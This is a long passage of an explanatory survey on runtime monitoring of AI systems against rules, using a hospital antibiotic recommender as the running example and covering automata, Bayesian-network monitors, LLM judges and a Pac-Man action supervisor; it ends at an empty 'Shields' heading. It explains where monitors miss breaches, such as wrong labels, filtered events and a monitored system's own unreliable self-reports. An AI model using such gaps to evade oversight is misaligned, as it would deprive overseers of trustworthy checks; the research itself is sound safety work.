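The noon dose is fine because a nurse already knew about the morning's alert. The message at 16:05 comes five minutes too late, and the automaton cannot leave the violated state. The breach is also recorded at the moment a nurse acted, although the recommender had failed to inform anyone. Dastani and colleagues list assigning blame among the field's open challenges, since whoever breaks a norm may not be at fault.

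If the automaton stays in its violated state permanently, it can't report a second breach, so the hospital should start a new one for each alert. The hospital also needs a separate automaton for each patient. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns that without some identifier, a monitor can count approval for one task as approval for another. On the ward, a message about the patient in bed 4 would end the duty to inform a nurse about the patient in bed 5. The procedure checks for the trigger before it checks for the deadline, so an alert and a dose in the same step count as a breach unless someone also informs a nurse in that step. If each step lasts 15 minutes, a dose given ten minutes before an alert could count as a breach.

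### What a finite record cannot settle

The table never shows "satisfied", because another alert could always follow while the patient remains on the ward. The standing rule therefore has no final answer during that time, but the duty created by the 09:10 alert does, because the recommender fulfilled it at 09:40.

Other rules can reach "satisfied" early. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, a C++ program must not start a new thread (a strand of work that runs in parallel) until it has finished initialising. After that, nothing can break the rule, so the monitor can stop. A ward rule against giving penicillin until someone has checked for allergies works the same way.

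Suppose the alert rule had no deadline and required the recommender only to inform a nurse at some point. The verdict would remain "not yet known" however long the monitor ran, because after any finite record the recommender could still either comply or fail to. Bauer and colleagues call a record from which neither final verdict is reachable an *ugly prefix*. By contrast, if a rule forbids something from ever happening, any breach shows up in a finite record. Bauer and colleagues give a counterexample to the popular belief that monitoring suits only rules of this kind. Still, the practical advice for a protocol committee is to give every duty a deadline.

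Compliance with a rule can also be judged when a hospital stay ends. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which uses automata to check the actions of language-model agents. If a rule requires a response to some trigger, ContrAgent treats the rule as active while the response is outstanding, and as failed if the session ends without one. A hospital could likewise flag every unanswered alert at discharge, which would be useful for an audit but too late to help the patient.

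Checking some rules requires arithmetic as well as tracking the order of events. For example, a hospital might want no more than 5 per cent of its patients to receive the reserved antibiotic in any thirty-day period. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that plain temporal logic cannot add up numbers, so limits on a rate over a moving time window need a more expressive language. Xiao and colleagues handle simple totals by keeping counters outside the formula, so the formula only has to refer to a fact such as "fewer than three calls so far".

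### Weakening a rule until the monitor can check it

A monitor often doesn't receive every fact that the rule mentions, though the discussion so far has assumed it does. Ferrando's condition for an exact verdict in this case is that any two histories that produce the same observations must have the same correct verdict. If one history breaches the rule and the other doesn't, no program that relies on those observations can tell them apart.

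Engineers can create this problem themselves by filtering out events that seem irrelevant. Ferrando gives the example of a rule that requires an approval within the last six observations. If someone removes routine diagnostic events from the stream to save time, an approval that was too old may now fall within the last six, and the unchanged rule would accept it.

Alechina and colleagues ask what to do when better observation is too expensive or impossible. Their example is a 60 mph limit on a stretch of ring road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It gives the same reading for a car at 60, which obeys the limit, and a car at 70, which breaks it, so the monitor has to return "undefined" for both.

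Alechina and colleagues replace the rule with a weaker one that the camera can check. The original rule obliges drivers to pass the camera at 60, and the new one obliges them to pass it at 60 or 70. The monitor now flags only drivers doing 80, who also broke the original rule, and misses those doing 70. For obligations in general, the method narrows the trigger and the deadline to conditions that the monitor can confirm, and widens the required act to the smallest observable condition that includes it. They prove that no rule the monitor can check misses fewer breaches without also flagging some compliant runs. Finding the weaker rule can take exponential time, and they argue that no method can avoid this.

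The same method works for the alert rule. Suppose the monitor can confirm that a message reached a nurse's phone, but not that the nurse read it. If the recommender can inform people only through these messages, a nurse who knows about the alert must have received a message. The hospital can therefore weaken the rule to "deliver a message before the next dose". The monitor will miss cases where the nurse doesn't read the message, but it will never flag a case where the nurse knew. If a doctor may also pass on the alert in person, however, a nurse can know without receiving a message, and the only weaker rule that avoids false flags is one that nobody can break.

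Alechina and colleagues weaken rules in this direction so that no agent is penalised unfairly. A recommender doesn't suffer from penalties, and on a ward a missed breach may be worse than a needless flag. The hospital could instead strengthen the rule by requiring a nurse to press "acknowledge" before the dose. If nurses pressed it only after reading the message, the monitor would catch every real breach, but it would also flag some cases in which the nurse had heard the news in person. Ferrando describes the same choice for a monitor that can stop an action, where rejecting every ambiguous request blocks the unsafe ones but also some safe ones.

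*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look correct given everything in an agent's context but break the organisation's policy because of a fact stored elsewhere. Its checker, Sentinel, keeps the organisation's facts in a graph, works out what each proposed action would change, and tests the result against the rules. This is a reason for a hospital to connect its monitor to the full patient record and not just to the recommender's input. If another clinic has recorded that the first antibiotic failed, a monitor without that record will flag a legitimate prescription.

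### A correct rule with a wrong label

Wrong facts are more dangerous than missing ones because they produce a definite answer instead of "undefined". Most of the theory does not address this danger. Bauer and colleagues start from states already described as lists of true and false facts. Alechina and colleagues let some facts be missing but assume that the answers the monitor does get are correct.

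If the 09:40 message in the table instead goes to a nurse whose shift has ended, and the nurse's phone acknowledges it automatically, the labelling function wrongly records "informed". The automaton then returns to *clear*, and the noon dose passes without a flag although nobody on the ward knows about the alert. The rule and the automaton are both correct, and an auditor who replays the log will get the same result every time.

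The monitor can also report a violation that didn't happen, and this error is just as final. If a doctor tells the nurse about the second alert at 15:45 and nobody enters this in the record, the automaton moves to *violated* at 16:00. By definition, this verdict means that no later event could satisfy the rule, and it comes with no warning that the record is incomplete. A monitor could attach a degree of confidence to each label, but a standard automaton accepts only true or false.

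Who supplies the label therefore matters as much as how it is computed. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe a buyer whose finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier's report counts as proof of payment, the supplier can withhold the report and get the department punished. If a message from the department counts, the department can send one without paying. Modgil and colleagues conclude that the parties must agree in advance on what counts as fulfilment and on a trusted observer to report it. In this example, the observer might be the bank.

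The hospital should apply this to its recommender. A label based on the recommender's own log entry that it informed a nurse comes from the system being monitored. An entry from the phone system would be better evidence, and a nurse's own confirmation better still. Ferrando makes the same point about language models, whose statement that someone approved an action is no evidence of approval. Independent evidence also matters because the recommender adapts. If retraining changes how it words its messages, a labelling function that searches for certain phrases may stop working, even though the rule and the automaton have not changed.

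Hospitals can estimate how often labels are wrong by having people compare a sample of them with what happened. Wu and Gong did something similar for whole verdicts. They marked each test case in advance as a violation or not, then read all 600 records of what five models did and changed 32 of the marks, or 5.3 per cent. Their test cases were artificial and they had written the policies themselves, so a ward's records are unlikely to contain fewer wrong labels.

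### Monitoring systems that nobody can read

An automaton can monitor the recommender without access to its internals, but this limits the rules it can check. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) treats monitoring a language model as partial observation, since an outside program can observe the outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities, but not the full state of the model's reasoning. A monitor that receives one recommendation at a time therefore cannot check a rule against recommending a cheaper drug *because* a patient is old.

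Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, proposes approximating an opaque system with a readable decision tree, in which a series of simple questions leads to an action. She and her colleagues had earlier shown that such trees can approximate controllers trained by reinforcement learning and reveal weaknesses in their safety. In her plan, a monitor uses this kind of abstraction to detect violations of a safety property and reports them to human operators. The operators inspect the failure, and if they change the property, the monitor adapts.

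A tree fitted to the hospital's recommender might contain a branch that leads from "no earlier antibiotic" and "high fever" to the reserved drug. A pharmacist could spot the conflict with the protocol before any such patient arrived, which an automaton fed with live cases can't do. But the tree simplifies the recommender, which may not behave as the branch suggests, so staff should test a suspicious branch on the recommender itself. The recommender may also break the rule in some rare case that the tree leaves out. Staff would also have to fit a new tree after every retraining. Lukina's paper is a one-page outline without experiments, and she acknowledges that monitors may not recognise problems outside their specification.

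In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) judge whether an opaque system's output is *reasonable* without changing the system. Their monitor takes a log in a standard format and adds background knowledge, for instance from a database of common-sense facts. A reasoner applies explicit rules to the result and records which rules it used, and another component turns that record into a readable explanation. For a self-driving car, Gilpin and Kagal took the rules from the Massachusetts driving manual, and they note that people could use another state's rules instead.

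On 100 scene descriptions, half of them unreasonable, the monitor was right 82 per cent of the time. It was right on all 24 driving cases, but these covered every combination of four traffic-light conditions, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the rules were written as intended. For the scene descriptions, the monitor had to extract concepts from a sentence and connect them through common-sense knowledge, which probably explains much of the lower score. One hundred people recruited online rated 40 of the explanations for how convincing they were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5, though a convincing explanation can still rest on a wrong label.

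### Language models as detectors

A language model can read a rule and a record of events in ordinary language, so the hospital would need neither the formula nor the labelling function. He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They generated 80 stories about a family of four. Each story had between 6 and 30 events, such as "Peter entered the study", and some irrelevant details, such as a cat meowing. Three models judged whether the family in each story had broken any of ten household rules. Three people also judged each story, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

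Llama 2 agreed with the human judges 58 per cent of the time, Mixtral 81 per cent and ChatGPT-4 86 per cent. Despite its high overall agreement, ChatGPT-4 missed 51 per cent of the violations, though it wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the cases in which nobody had broken the rule. These rates imply that only about a fifth of the 800 judgements concerned violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have agreed with the judges about 79 per cent of the time, almost as often as Mixtral.

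Part of this weakness may come from the scoring. The models could also answer "cannot be determined", and ChatGPT-4 often did. The human judges never chose that option, so He and colleagues counted it as "no violation". For some of the missed violations, the model may have declined to judge, which a hospital would want to treat differently from a finding of no violation.

Results also varied with the type of rule. ChatGPT-4 did better on prohibitions (90 per cent) than on obligations (83 per cent). It was right every time on the rule about entering an occupied bathroom, but only 63 per cent of the time on the rule about keeping vegetables in the refrigerator. He and colleagues also had to try several prompts, and ended up telling the models who the parents were, where everyone was at the start, and that an event had not occurred unless the story mentioned it. An automaton's designer has to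 settle the same questions, but does so once and in a form that other people can inspect.

The models in that study are now very old. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five newer models, also no longer current, 30 short stories about familiar norms such as queueing and not littering. They asked eight questions about each story, including what the norm was, whether someone had broken it and whether anyone had scolded the offender. The models averaged 95 per cent, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 99 per cent. Comparing these scores with the earlier study's can't show how much detection has improved, because these stories were simpler and many of the questions weren't about violations.

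Chowdhury and colleagues then turned the same stories into four-panel comic strips and repeated the questions, and average accuracy fell to 84 per cent. The norms and questions were identical, so the drop must come from working out what happened, although some of the drawings may have been unclear. One outside judge agreed with all the reference answers for the written stories about knocking on doors but disagreed with a few for the pictures. Labelling errors evidently still occur when a single model reads the facts and applies the rule, and they are harder to find because there is no separate list of facts to check. The models also struggled with norms about norms. Their median score was 75 per cent when a bystander punished other bystanders for not punishing an offender.

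More recent detectors have more structure. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), one agent reports another, and a language model receives the norms, the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report. It returns 1 for a clear violation, 0 for none and 0.5 for uncertain cases, with an explanation of one to three sentences. The middle score records uncertainty, which the scoring in the household study had removed. It differs from an automaton's "not yet known", which means that later events could still decide the verdict, even when every fact so far is certain.

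### Choosing between automata and language models

For rules that both can check, the automaton is cheaper to run. Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with language-model judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks. Its results were competitive, and its checks on actions before they took place were orders of magnitude faster. The automaton also gives the same verdict on every replay of the same record, whereas a language model's verdict can vary. But people must first write the formulas and define the facts, so a hospital with a rule that applies twice a year may spend less on a few calls to a language model.

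A language model can check more kinds of rules than an automaton can. The tool in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) can detect and enforce only policies with objective criteria, so its developers first had to pick these out by hand from the instructions in each benchmark. "Inform a nurse before the next dose" would qualify, but "Explain the risks in terms that the patient can understand" would not, because someone or something has to judge the explanation, whichever automaton is used.

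The two also explain their verdicts differently. Dastani and colleagues cite a system that reports exactly which event caused the violation, and the table above likewise shows the 16:00 dose, with an alert outstanding since 15:30. A nurse can check both entries against the chart. A language model's explanation may be easier to read and may include considerations that no formula contains, but the model generates it as text, with no guarantee that it describes how the model reached its score.

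Many protocols contain both kinds of rule, so a hospital will probably want to combine the methods. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) chooses the method for each check according to the evidence needed. Fixed tests cover whatever a program can verify directly, such as the arguments of a command or a change in a database, and a language model judges only violations that require interpretation. The judge sees the request and the record of actions but not the agent's hidden reasoning, so the agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it.

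A closer combination would let a language model supply single facts to an automaton. Suppose a doctor must explain the risks before the first dose. The model would read the consultation note and decide whether it contains an explanation, and the automaton would track whether the explanation came before the dose. The model would then answer a narrower question than whether anyone broke the protocol, and staff could check a sample of its labels and correct them. The verdict could still be wrong if the model misread the note.

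## Checking a black-box system with a Bayesian network of acceptable behaviour

An automaton needs every fact to be true or false, but facts on a ward are often uncertain. The protocol may permit the reserved antibiotic once a first drug has "failed", yet on the second day the fever is lower, a blood test is worse and the notes from the previous clinic are missing. *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) presents a monitor for such cases. It keeps the separate, readable model of prescriptions from Onnes's framework, but uses probabilities instead of formulas.

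### Inputs, output and context

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993), Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues describe CHILD, a network they built with specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It helps diagnose newborn babies with heart defects from details that another hospital reports by telephone. A single table of every combination of values of its 20 variables would have about a billion entries, but because of the arrows the experts had to supply only 230 numbers. When someone enters an observation, a program updates all the other probabilities. CHILD initially gives a 22 per cent probability to PAIVS, a defect in which the valve to the lungs is closed. A report that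 the left ventricle has thickened raises this to 64 per cent.

The monitor's network contains the AI system's *inputs* (i), its *output* (o), and *context* variables (c), which describe circumstances relevant to the local norms. For the antibiotic recommender, the inputs might be symptoms and laboratory values, the output might be a choice between the reserved drug and the first-line drug, and the context might be the patient's earlier treatment. The monitor enters all three into the network and calculates how well the output fits.

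### From rare cases to conflicting ones

The simplest measure of fit is likelihood, the probability of the whole case. Onnes and colleagues cite a monitor for ships that flagged any behaviour whose likelihood fell below a limit set by experts. But this method can flag permitted behaviour just because it is rare.

A measure by Finn Jensen avoids this by comparing the probability of the observations together with what it would be if they were unrelated:

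confl(e₁, …, eₙ) = log [ P(e₁) · … · P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

Suppose two findings each have a probability of 10 per cent. If they were unrelated, both would occur in 1 per cent of cases. If the network assigns the pair a probability of 5 per cent, the pair is still rare, but the measure is negative, which means the findings support each other. If the network assigns the pair 0.1 per cent, the measure is positive and the findings conflict.

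Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, tried the measure on a coal-fired power plant. They trained a network on 9,600 sets of 87 readings from normal operation, then gave it data from a period when a pipe carrying coal into the plant clogged. The measure turned positive at observation 1,136 and stayed positive. The engineers, whom they consulted only afterwards, placed the blockage between observations 1,100 and 1,144.

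Nielsen and Jensen also explain how the measure can miss a fault. The total conflict across two groups of observations is the conflict within each group plus the conflict between the groups. If the observations within a group agree strongly, that group's conflict is negative and can keep the total from rising above zero even when the two groups conflict.

In a hospital, this would cause two kinds of error. Four symptoms that fit together well could hide a treatment that doesn't suit them, and symptoms that contradict one another could trigger a flag against a perfectly good treatment. An unusual patient is not the recommender's fault. In their first paper on the method, Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract the conflict within the input from the total. What remains is the conflict between input and output, which they call IOconfl:

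IOconfl(o, i | c) = log [ P(o | c) · P(i | c) / P(o, i | c) ]

All the probabilities come from the network and are conditional on the context c. Since P(o, i | c) equals P(o | i, c) · P(i | c), the formula simplifies to log [ P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) ]. It compares the output's probability in this context before and after the network receives the input.

### The threshold

Jensen's measure has a natural threshold of zero. With IOconfl, that threshold flags any output that the input makes less probable, even if the output is still by far the best choice. In their second paper on the method, Onnes and colleagues derive a replacement.

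They assume that the AI system returns whichever output it considers most probable. If there are r possible outputs, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/r, because otherwise the probabilities could not add up to 1. If the network agreed with the AI system, P(o | i, c) would therefore also be at least 1/r, and the ratio P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) could not exceed r · P(o | c). A higher ratio means that the network disagrees with the system, presumably because of the context. The monitor should therefore raise a flag when

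IOconfl(o, i | c) > log [ r · P(o | c) ]

Onnes and colleagues call this threshold dynamic because it varies with the context and the output. But P(o | c) appears on both sides and cancels out. Without the logarithms, the condition is P(o | c) / P(o | i, c) > r · P(o | c), and dividing by P(o | c) leaves 1 / P(o | i, c) > r. The monitor thus flags an output exactly when

P(o | i, c) < 1/r

The new threshold is fixed, and the context matters only through its effect on the output's final probability. A hospital that uses this threshold doesn't need to calculate conflict.

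The two thresholds can give opposite verdicts. The table shows two invented patients in different contexts, with two possible drugs (r = 2):

| | Patient A: reserved drug | Patient B: first-line drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in this context before the input | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the input | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Default threshold (flag if the ratio exceeds 1) | no flag | flag |
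| New threshold (flag if the ratio exceeds r times the first row) | no more than 0.6 allowed: flag | no more than 1.8 allowed: no flag |

Patient A's symptoms make the reserved drug somewhat more acceptable, so the default threshold doesn't flag it, even though the network gives it a probability of 0.4 and the other drug 0.6. Patient B's symptoms make the first-line drug slightly less acceptable, so the default threshold flags it, even though the network gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other drug 0.2. The new threshold gives the more sensible result in both cases. The default is particularly unsuitable when the context restricts a drug, because the restriction has already made the drug improbable before the symptoms are considered, and the symptoms may not lower its probability further.

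With more than two outputs, the new threshold is lenient. If there are six possible diagnoses and the network gives the system's answer a probability of 20 per cent and another diagnosis 80 per cent, the monitor does not flag the answer, because 20 per cent is more than one in six.

### The test on the CHILD network

Onnes and colleagues compared three procedures, using CHILD as the model of acceptable behaviour. The inputs were four telephone reports (on grunting, carbon dioxide, the chest X-ray and thickening of the left ventricle), with 40 possible combinations. The output was one of six diseases, so the new cut-off was one in six, or about 17 per cent. The six contexts combined the baby's age group with whether the baby had lacked oxygen at birth.

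To simulate an AI system, they removed the context and the other 13 variables from CHILD and kept the probabilities that link the four reports to the diseases. For each combination of reports, they took the most probable disease under this smaller model as the system's output. They then checked each of the 40 input-output pairs in all six contexts, giving 240 cases.

| Procedure | What it flags | Flags in 240 cases |
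|---|---|---|
| Jensen's measure, threshold zero | Reports and diagnosis that together conflict | 28 |
| IOconfl, threshold zero | A diagnosis that the reports make less probable | 12 |
| IOconfl, new threshold | A diagnosis with a probability below 1/6 | 5 |

At least one procedure flagged 38 of the cases. Only six were flagged by more than one procedure, and one of those by all three. The 38 cases came from 13 of the 40 pairs, so for most combinations of reports the context made no difference to any procedure's result.

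The new threshold flagged five cases from five different pairs, each pair in only one context. In all five, the diagnosis was the most probable one given the four reports alone, but the baby's age and history lowered its probability to below 17 per cent, so at least one other disease became more probable.

One of the five concerned tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of four heart defects. The simulated system gave this diagnosis for a baby with a patchy X-ray and neither grunting nor a thickened left ventricle. Jensen's measure flagged the case in all six contexts, whereas IOconfl with a threshold of zero flagged it in none. Since the two measures differ only by the conflict within the input, Jensen's flags must have come from conflict among the reports, not from the diagnosis. The new threshold flagged the case only for babies up to three days old who had lacked oxygen at birth. The default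 threshold missed it in that context because Fallot was already improbable before the reports, and they did not make it less probable.

### Problems with the test

Onnes and colleagues derived the simulated system from CHILD so that only the context could cause a disagreement. This also settled part of the result in advance. Without context, the new threshold could not have flagged anything, because the system's answer always had a probability of at least one in six. Nor could it have flagged a pair in all six contexts. The system's probability for a diagnosis is a weighted average of the probabilities in the six contexts, so if that average is at least one in six, at least one of the six must be too. The experiment therefore confirms that the new threshold responds to context, but the set-up allowed few other results.

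A developer could have prevented all five flags by also giving the simulated system the baby's age and history as inputs. A real recommender also has errors from different training data or a poor fit, and those might cause most of the flags. Onnes and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can trigger the monitor and are hard to check for because the AI system's probabilities are unknown.

Onnes and colleagues also counted flags without knowing which of the 240 diagnoses were unacceptable. The new threshold raised five flags, 23 fewer than Jensen's measure, so it may have spared doctors 23 needless interruptions or missed 23 bad diagnoses. The researchers say they cannot tell which procedure is better, and that finding out would require a paediatric cardiologist and an assessment of CHILD itself. Spiegelhalter and colleagues intended CHILD as a demonstration of what was technically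 possible, and perhaps as an educational tool.

A more basic difficulty is that CHILD contains no norms. It records specialists' beliefs about which diseases produce which signs, so it is a descriptive model, the kind that Onnes and colleagues themselves consider unsuitable for monitoring norms. A flag on Fallot meant that the diagnosis was probably wrong, although no hospital rule forbade it. The experiment in effect tested a second opinion from a model with more information. Whether the method can detect a breach of protocol remains untested.

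### A low probability is not a prohibition

In a model of real norms, someone would have to decide what the probabilities mean. Suppose a protocol permits two drugs, one for almost everyone and one for the few patients who can't swallow tablets. If the experts base the probabilities on how often each drug is appropriate, the second may get 5 per cent. The monitor will then flag it for the patients who need it, unless the network has a variable for trouble swallowing.

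The cut-off of 1/r works perfectly if the experts divide the probability evenly among the permitted outputs and give the others zero. With k permitted outputs, each gets 1/k, which is never below 1/r, so the monitor flags exactly the forbidden outputs. But a plain list of permitted treatments would do the same, and the reason for using a network was to handle uncertainty.

The cut-off can fail badly when the facts are uncertain. Imagine a recommender that chooses among 25 treatments, as many as Raghu and colleagues' sepsis system had. The network gives a 10 per cent probability that the first drug failed. If it did fail, the protocol permits the reserved drug and one other, so each gets a probability of 50 per cent. If it didn't, the reserved drug gets zero. The reserved drug's overall probability is therefore 5 per cent, above the cut-off of 1/25, or 4 per cent. The monitor doesn't flag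 a recommendation of the reserved drug, although there is a 90 per cent chance that the protocol forbids it. With only two treatments, the cut-off would be 50 per cent and the monitor would flag the same recommendation. A modeller could also lower the cut-off by listing the doses of other drugs as separate outputs.

Outright bans, the clearest norms a hospital could have, cause a different problem because they leave IOconfl undefined. If the protocol forbids a drug in some context whatever the symptoms, P(o | c) and P(o | i, c) are both zero, so IOconfl is zero divided by zero. Onnes and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. The simplified test still works, because zero is less than 1/r.

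A possible remedy is to add a yes-or-no variable to the network for whether the recommendation is acceptable. Several treatments could then all have a high probability of being acceptable, because their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent, and the number of treatments would no longer affect the cut-off. The hospital could choose that cut-off by comparing how bad each kind of error is, which Onnes and colleagues' formula has no term for. If a missed breach is four times as bad as a needless flag, the monitor should flag any recommendation that is less than 80 per cent likely to be acceptable. In the example with 25 treatments, the reserved drug would score 10 per cent, so the monitor would flag it.

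### When to use a network instead of rules

A network is most useful when a norm depends on facts that staff can only estimate. It can combine a slightly lower fever with a worse blood test to estimate how likely it is that the first drug failed, even when the previous clinic's notes are missing. An explicit rule would force someone to label the drug as failed or not, and the record would no longer show the uncertainty. A network can also represent exceptions that depend on several weak signs together, where experts agree on what matters but can't state a sharp condition.

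Explicit rules are better for bans, which need no probabilities, and for deadlines, because an automaton can keep track of an unanswered alert, while the network method checks only one input-output pair at a time. A rule-based monitor can also name the norm that the system broke. The network returns a number, and Onnes and colleagues leave tracing a flag back to a particular norm for future research.

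Nielsen and Jensen's method for tracing alerts removes the reading that contributes most to the conflict, then the next, until the conflict falls below a limit. For the clogged pipe, it pointed to the sensor for the coal's water content, because the pipe had no sensor. On a ward, the same method might show a doctor which symptom fits the treatment worst. It cannot identify a cause that the network has no variable for.

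People outside the field can apparently follow a Bayesian network's reasoning with help. In the user study *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), most participants understood the basic ideas, and verbal explanations of how the evidence changed a probability improved their understanding and trust. More trust is useful only if the network is correct, and its probability tables are harder to check than the arrows between its variables.

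### Where the numbers come from

The Utrecht group's later papers deal with this problem of filling in the tables. Onnes, Dastani and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints*, study *idioms*, which are reusable pieces of network for common patterns of reasoning. In one medical idiom, two diseases can cause the same symptom. A doctor who sees the symptom suspects both, but on confirming one of them has less reason to suspect the other. The paper uses lung cancer, coronary artery disease and chest pain to show that the arrows alone don't guarantee this pattern:

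| | First set of numbers | Second set of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of chest pain with both diseases | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| With lung cancer only | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| With coronary artery disease only | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| With neither | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Resulting probability of coronary artery disease, given chest pain | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| The same, once lung cancer is also known | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Both sets look plausible, and in both, each disease makes chest pain more likely. But with the first set, finding lung cancer makes coronary artery disease more probable, the opposite of what the idiom intends. Onnes and colleagues therefore add a condition to the idiom: the chance of the symptom with both diseases, multiplied by the chance with neither, must not exceed the product of the chances with each disease alone. The first set fails (0.24 against 0.175) and the second passes (0.09 against 0.525).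 They also note that absolute constraints, such as a probability of exactly zero, often suit laws and rules better than relative constraints do.

Experts who can state such conditions may still be unable to give exact probabilities. In *Maximum Entropy-Based Quantification for Probability Elicitation in Bayesian Networks* (2025), Onnes and Renooij calculate the one set of probabilities that satisfies the experts' constraints without adding further assumptions. The experts can then inspect the result and add constraints where it looks wrong. This suits a protocol committee, whose members are more likely to agree that one treatment is preferable to another than that it should have a probability of 0.7.

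Other work, including *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), investigates whether language models could replace the experts. This could save a great deal of work on the medical part of a network, such as how often a disease causes a fever. But it would defeat the purpose of the normative part, because the model would supply general medical opinion when the hospital needs its own rules.

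A hospital may also want to add local context to a network that has already been validated. In *Inverse Marginalisation for Safely Expanding Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and Renooij (2025) study how to add variables without changing the probabilities of the original ones, so that less of the validation needs repeating. They also give an algorithm that flags potentially unsafe additions. This approach suits a finer medical distinction but not a new restriction, because the original probabilities have to stay the same. If the hospital bans the reserved drug for untreated patients, the drug's probability of being acceptable must rise for everyone else to keep the overall probability unchanged.

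## Blocking or replacing actions that break a rule

If the monitor checks a recommendation before the order reaches the pharmacy, the hospital can block the order, replace it with a permitted treatment, or hold it until a doctor decides.

Letting an order through with a flag makes sense when delay is more dangerous than the breach, or when the rule may be wrong, but the flag can't prevent the breach if nobody reads it until after the first dose. Blocking suits irreversible acts, such as giving penicillin to an allergic patient, but it may leave the patient untreated, which can also break the protocol. Substituting another drug avoids that gap, but the software needs a ranking of the alternatives, and staff may not notice that the drug on the screen is not the one the recommender chose. Doctors can recognise exceptions that the rule writers missed, but don't have time to review every order.

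Most of the research is about blocking or replacing actions, and most of the experiments use simple games, where an agent has few possible actions and mistakes do no harm.

### The normative supervisor

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) added a rule checker to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. The player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld and colleagues gave the agent a rule against eating ghosts, which the game itself does not have, and called this version "vegan".

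The agent can move north, south, east or west, or stop. Before each move, the *normative supervisor* does the following:

1. It translates the state of the game into facts, for example that Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and that a scared ghost is in column 2, row 5.
2. It adds the norms, including the constitutive norms that matter in this state. Moving north would take Pac-Man to row 4, which the ghost could also enter on its next move, so moving north counts as eating the ghost.
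3. It runs SPINdle, the prover for defeasible deontic logic, which derives that Pac-Man must not move north.
4. It removes the forbidden actions from the list and passes the rest to the agent's policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The ghosts move at random, so in the second step the supervisor forbids any move that could end in eating one. It also generates new constitutive norms at every time step, which Neufeld and colleagues found faster than giving the prover every possible norm at once.

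When no permitted action remains, the supervisor tests each action by adding an obligation to take it and running the prover again. The action's score is the number of rules that apply minus the number that the added obligation defeats. The action with the highest score is the "lesser evil", and the policy breaks ties. This method can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another rule is broken. In one recorded state, Pac-Man had a scared ghost on either side, and every available move risked eating one. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still, and the supervisor then recommended only "stop".

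Counting broken rules is a crude way to measure how serious a breach is. On a hospital ward, leaving out a signature and giving penicillin to an allergic patient would each count as one breach, and breaking a ban that the rule writer stated twice would count as two. A hospital would need weights or priority levels, like those that Hatschka and colleagues attach to obligations.

### What the supervisor changed in Pac-Man

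Neufeld and colleagues played 1,000 games with each set of rules. The agent in the table had learned to hunt scared ghosts for points:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Do not eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
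| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten by more than 97 per cent and hardly affected the share of games won. The average score fell by about 400 points, but about 340 of those were points for ghosts that the agent no longer ate. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and working out a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

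About 43 ghosts still died in the 1,000 vegan games. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an earlier paper by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, reported none in 100 games with a less thoroughly trained agent, so a short test can make a filter look perfect. Nearly all the violations in the supervisor's log happened because Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. A death can also go unrecorded if Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet together, because the ghost becomes scared and is eaten in the same instant, after the supervisor has checked and permitted the move.

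The last two rows show what happened when the researchers tried to rule out such traps. Without power pellets the ghosts never become scared, so the agent can't eat them. It could still win, since only the ordinary food pellets count towards winning, but it rarely did. The ban created new places where a ghost could corner it. The policy also didn't take the ban into account, so it kept ranking the forbidden move highest. When the supervisor removed that move, the next best was sometimes "stop", and Pac-Man stood still until a ghost ate it. The rule in the last row closed off areas that contained ordinary food, so no compliant agent could have won.

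### Shields

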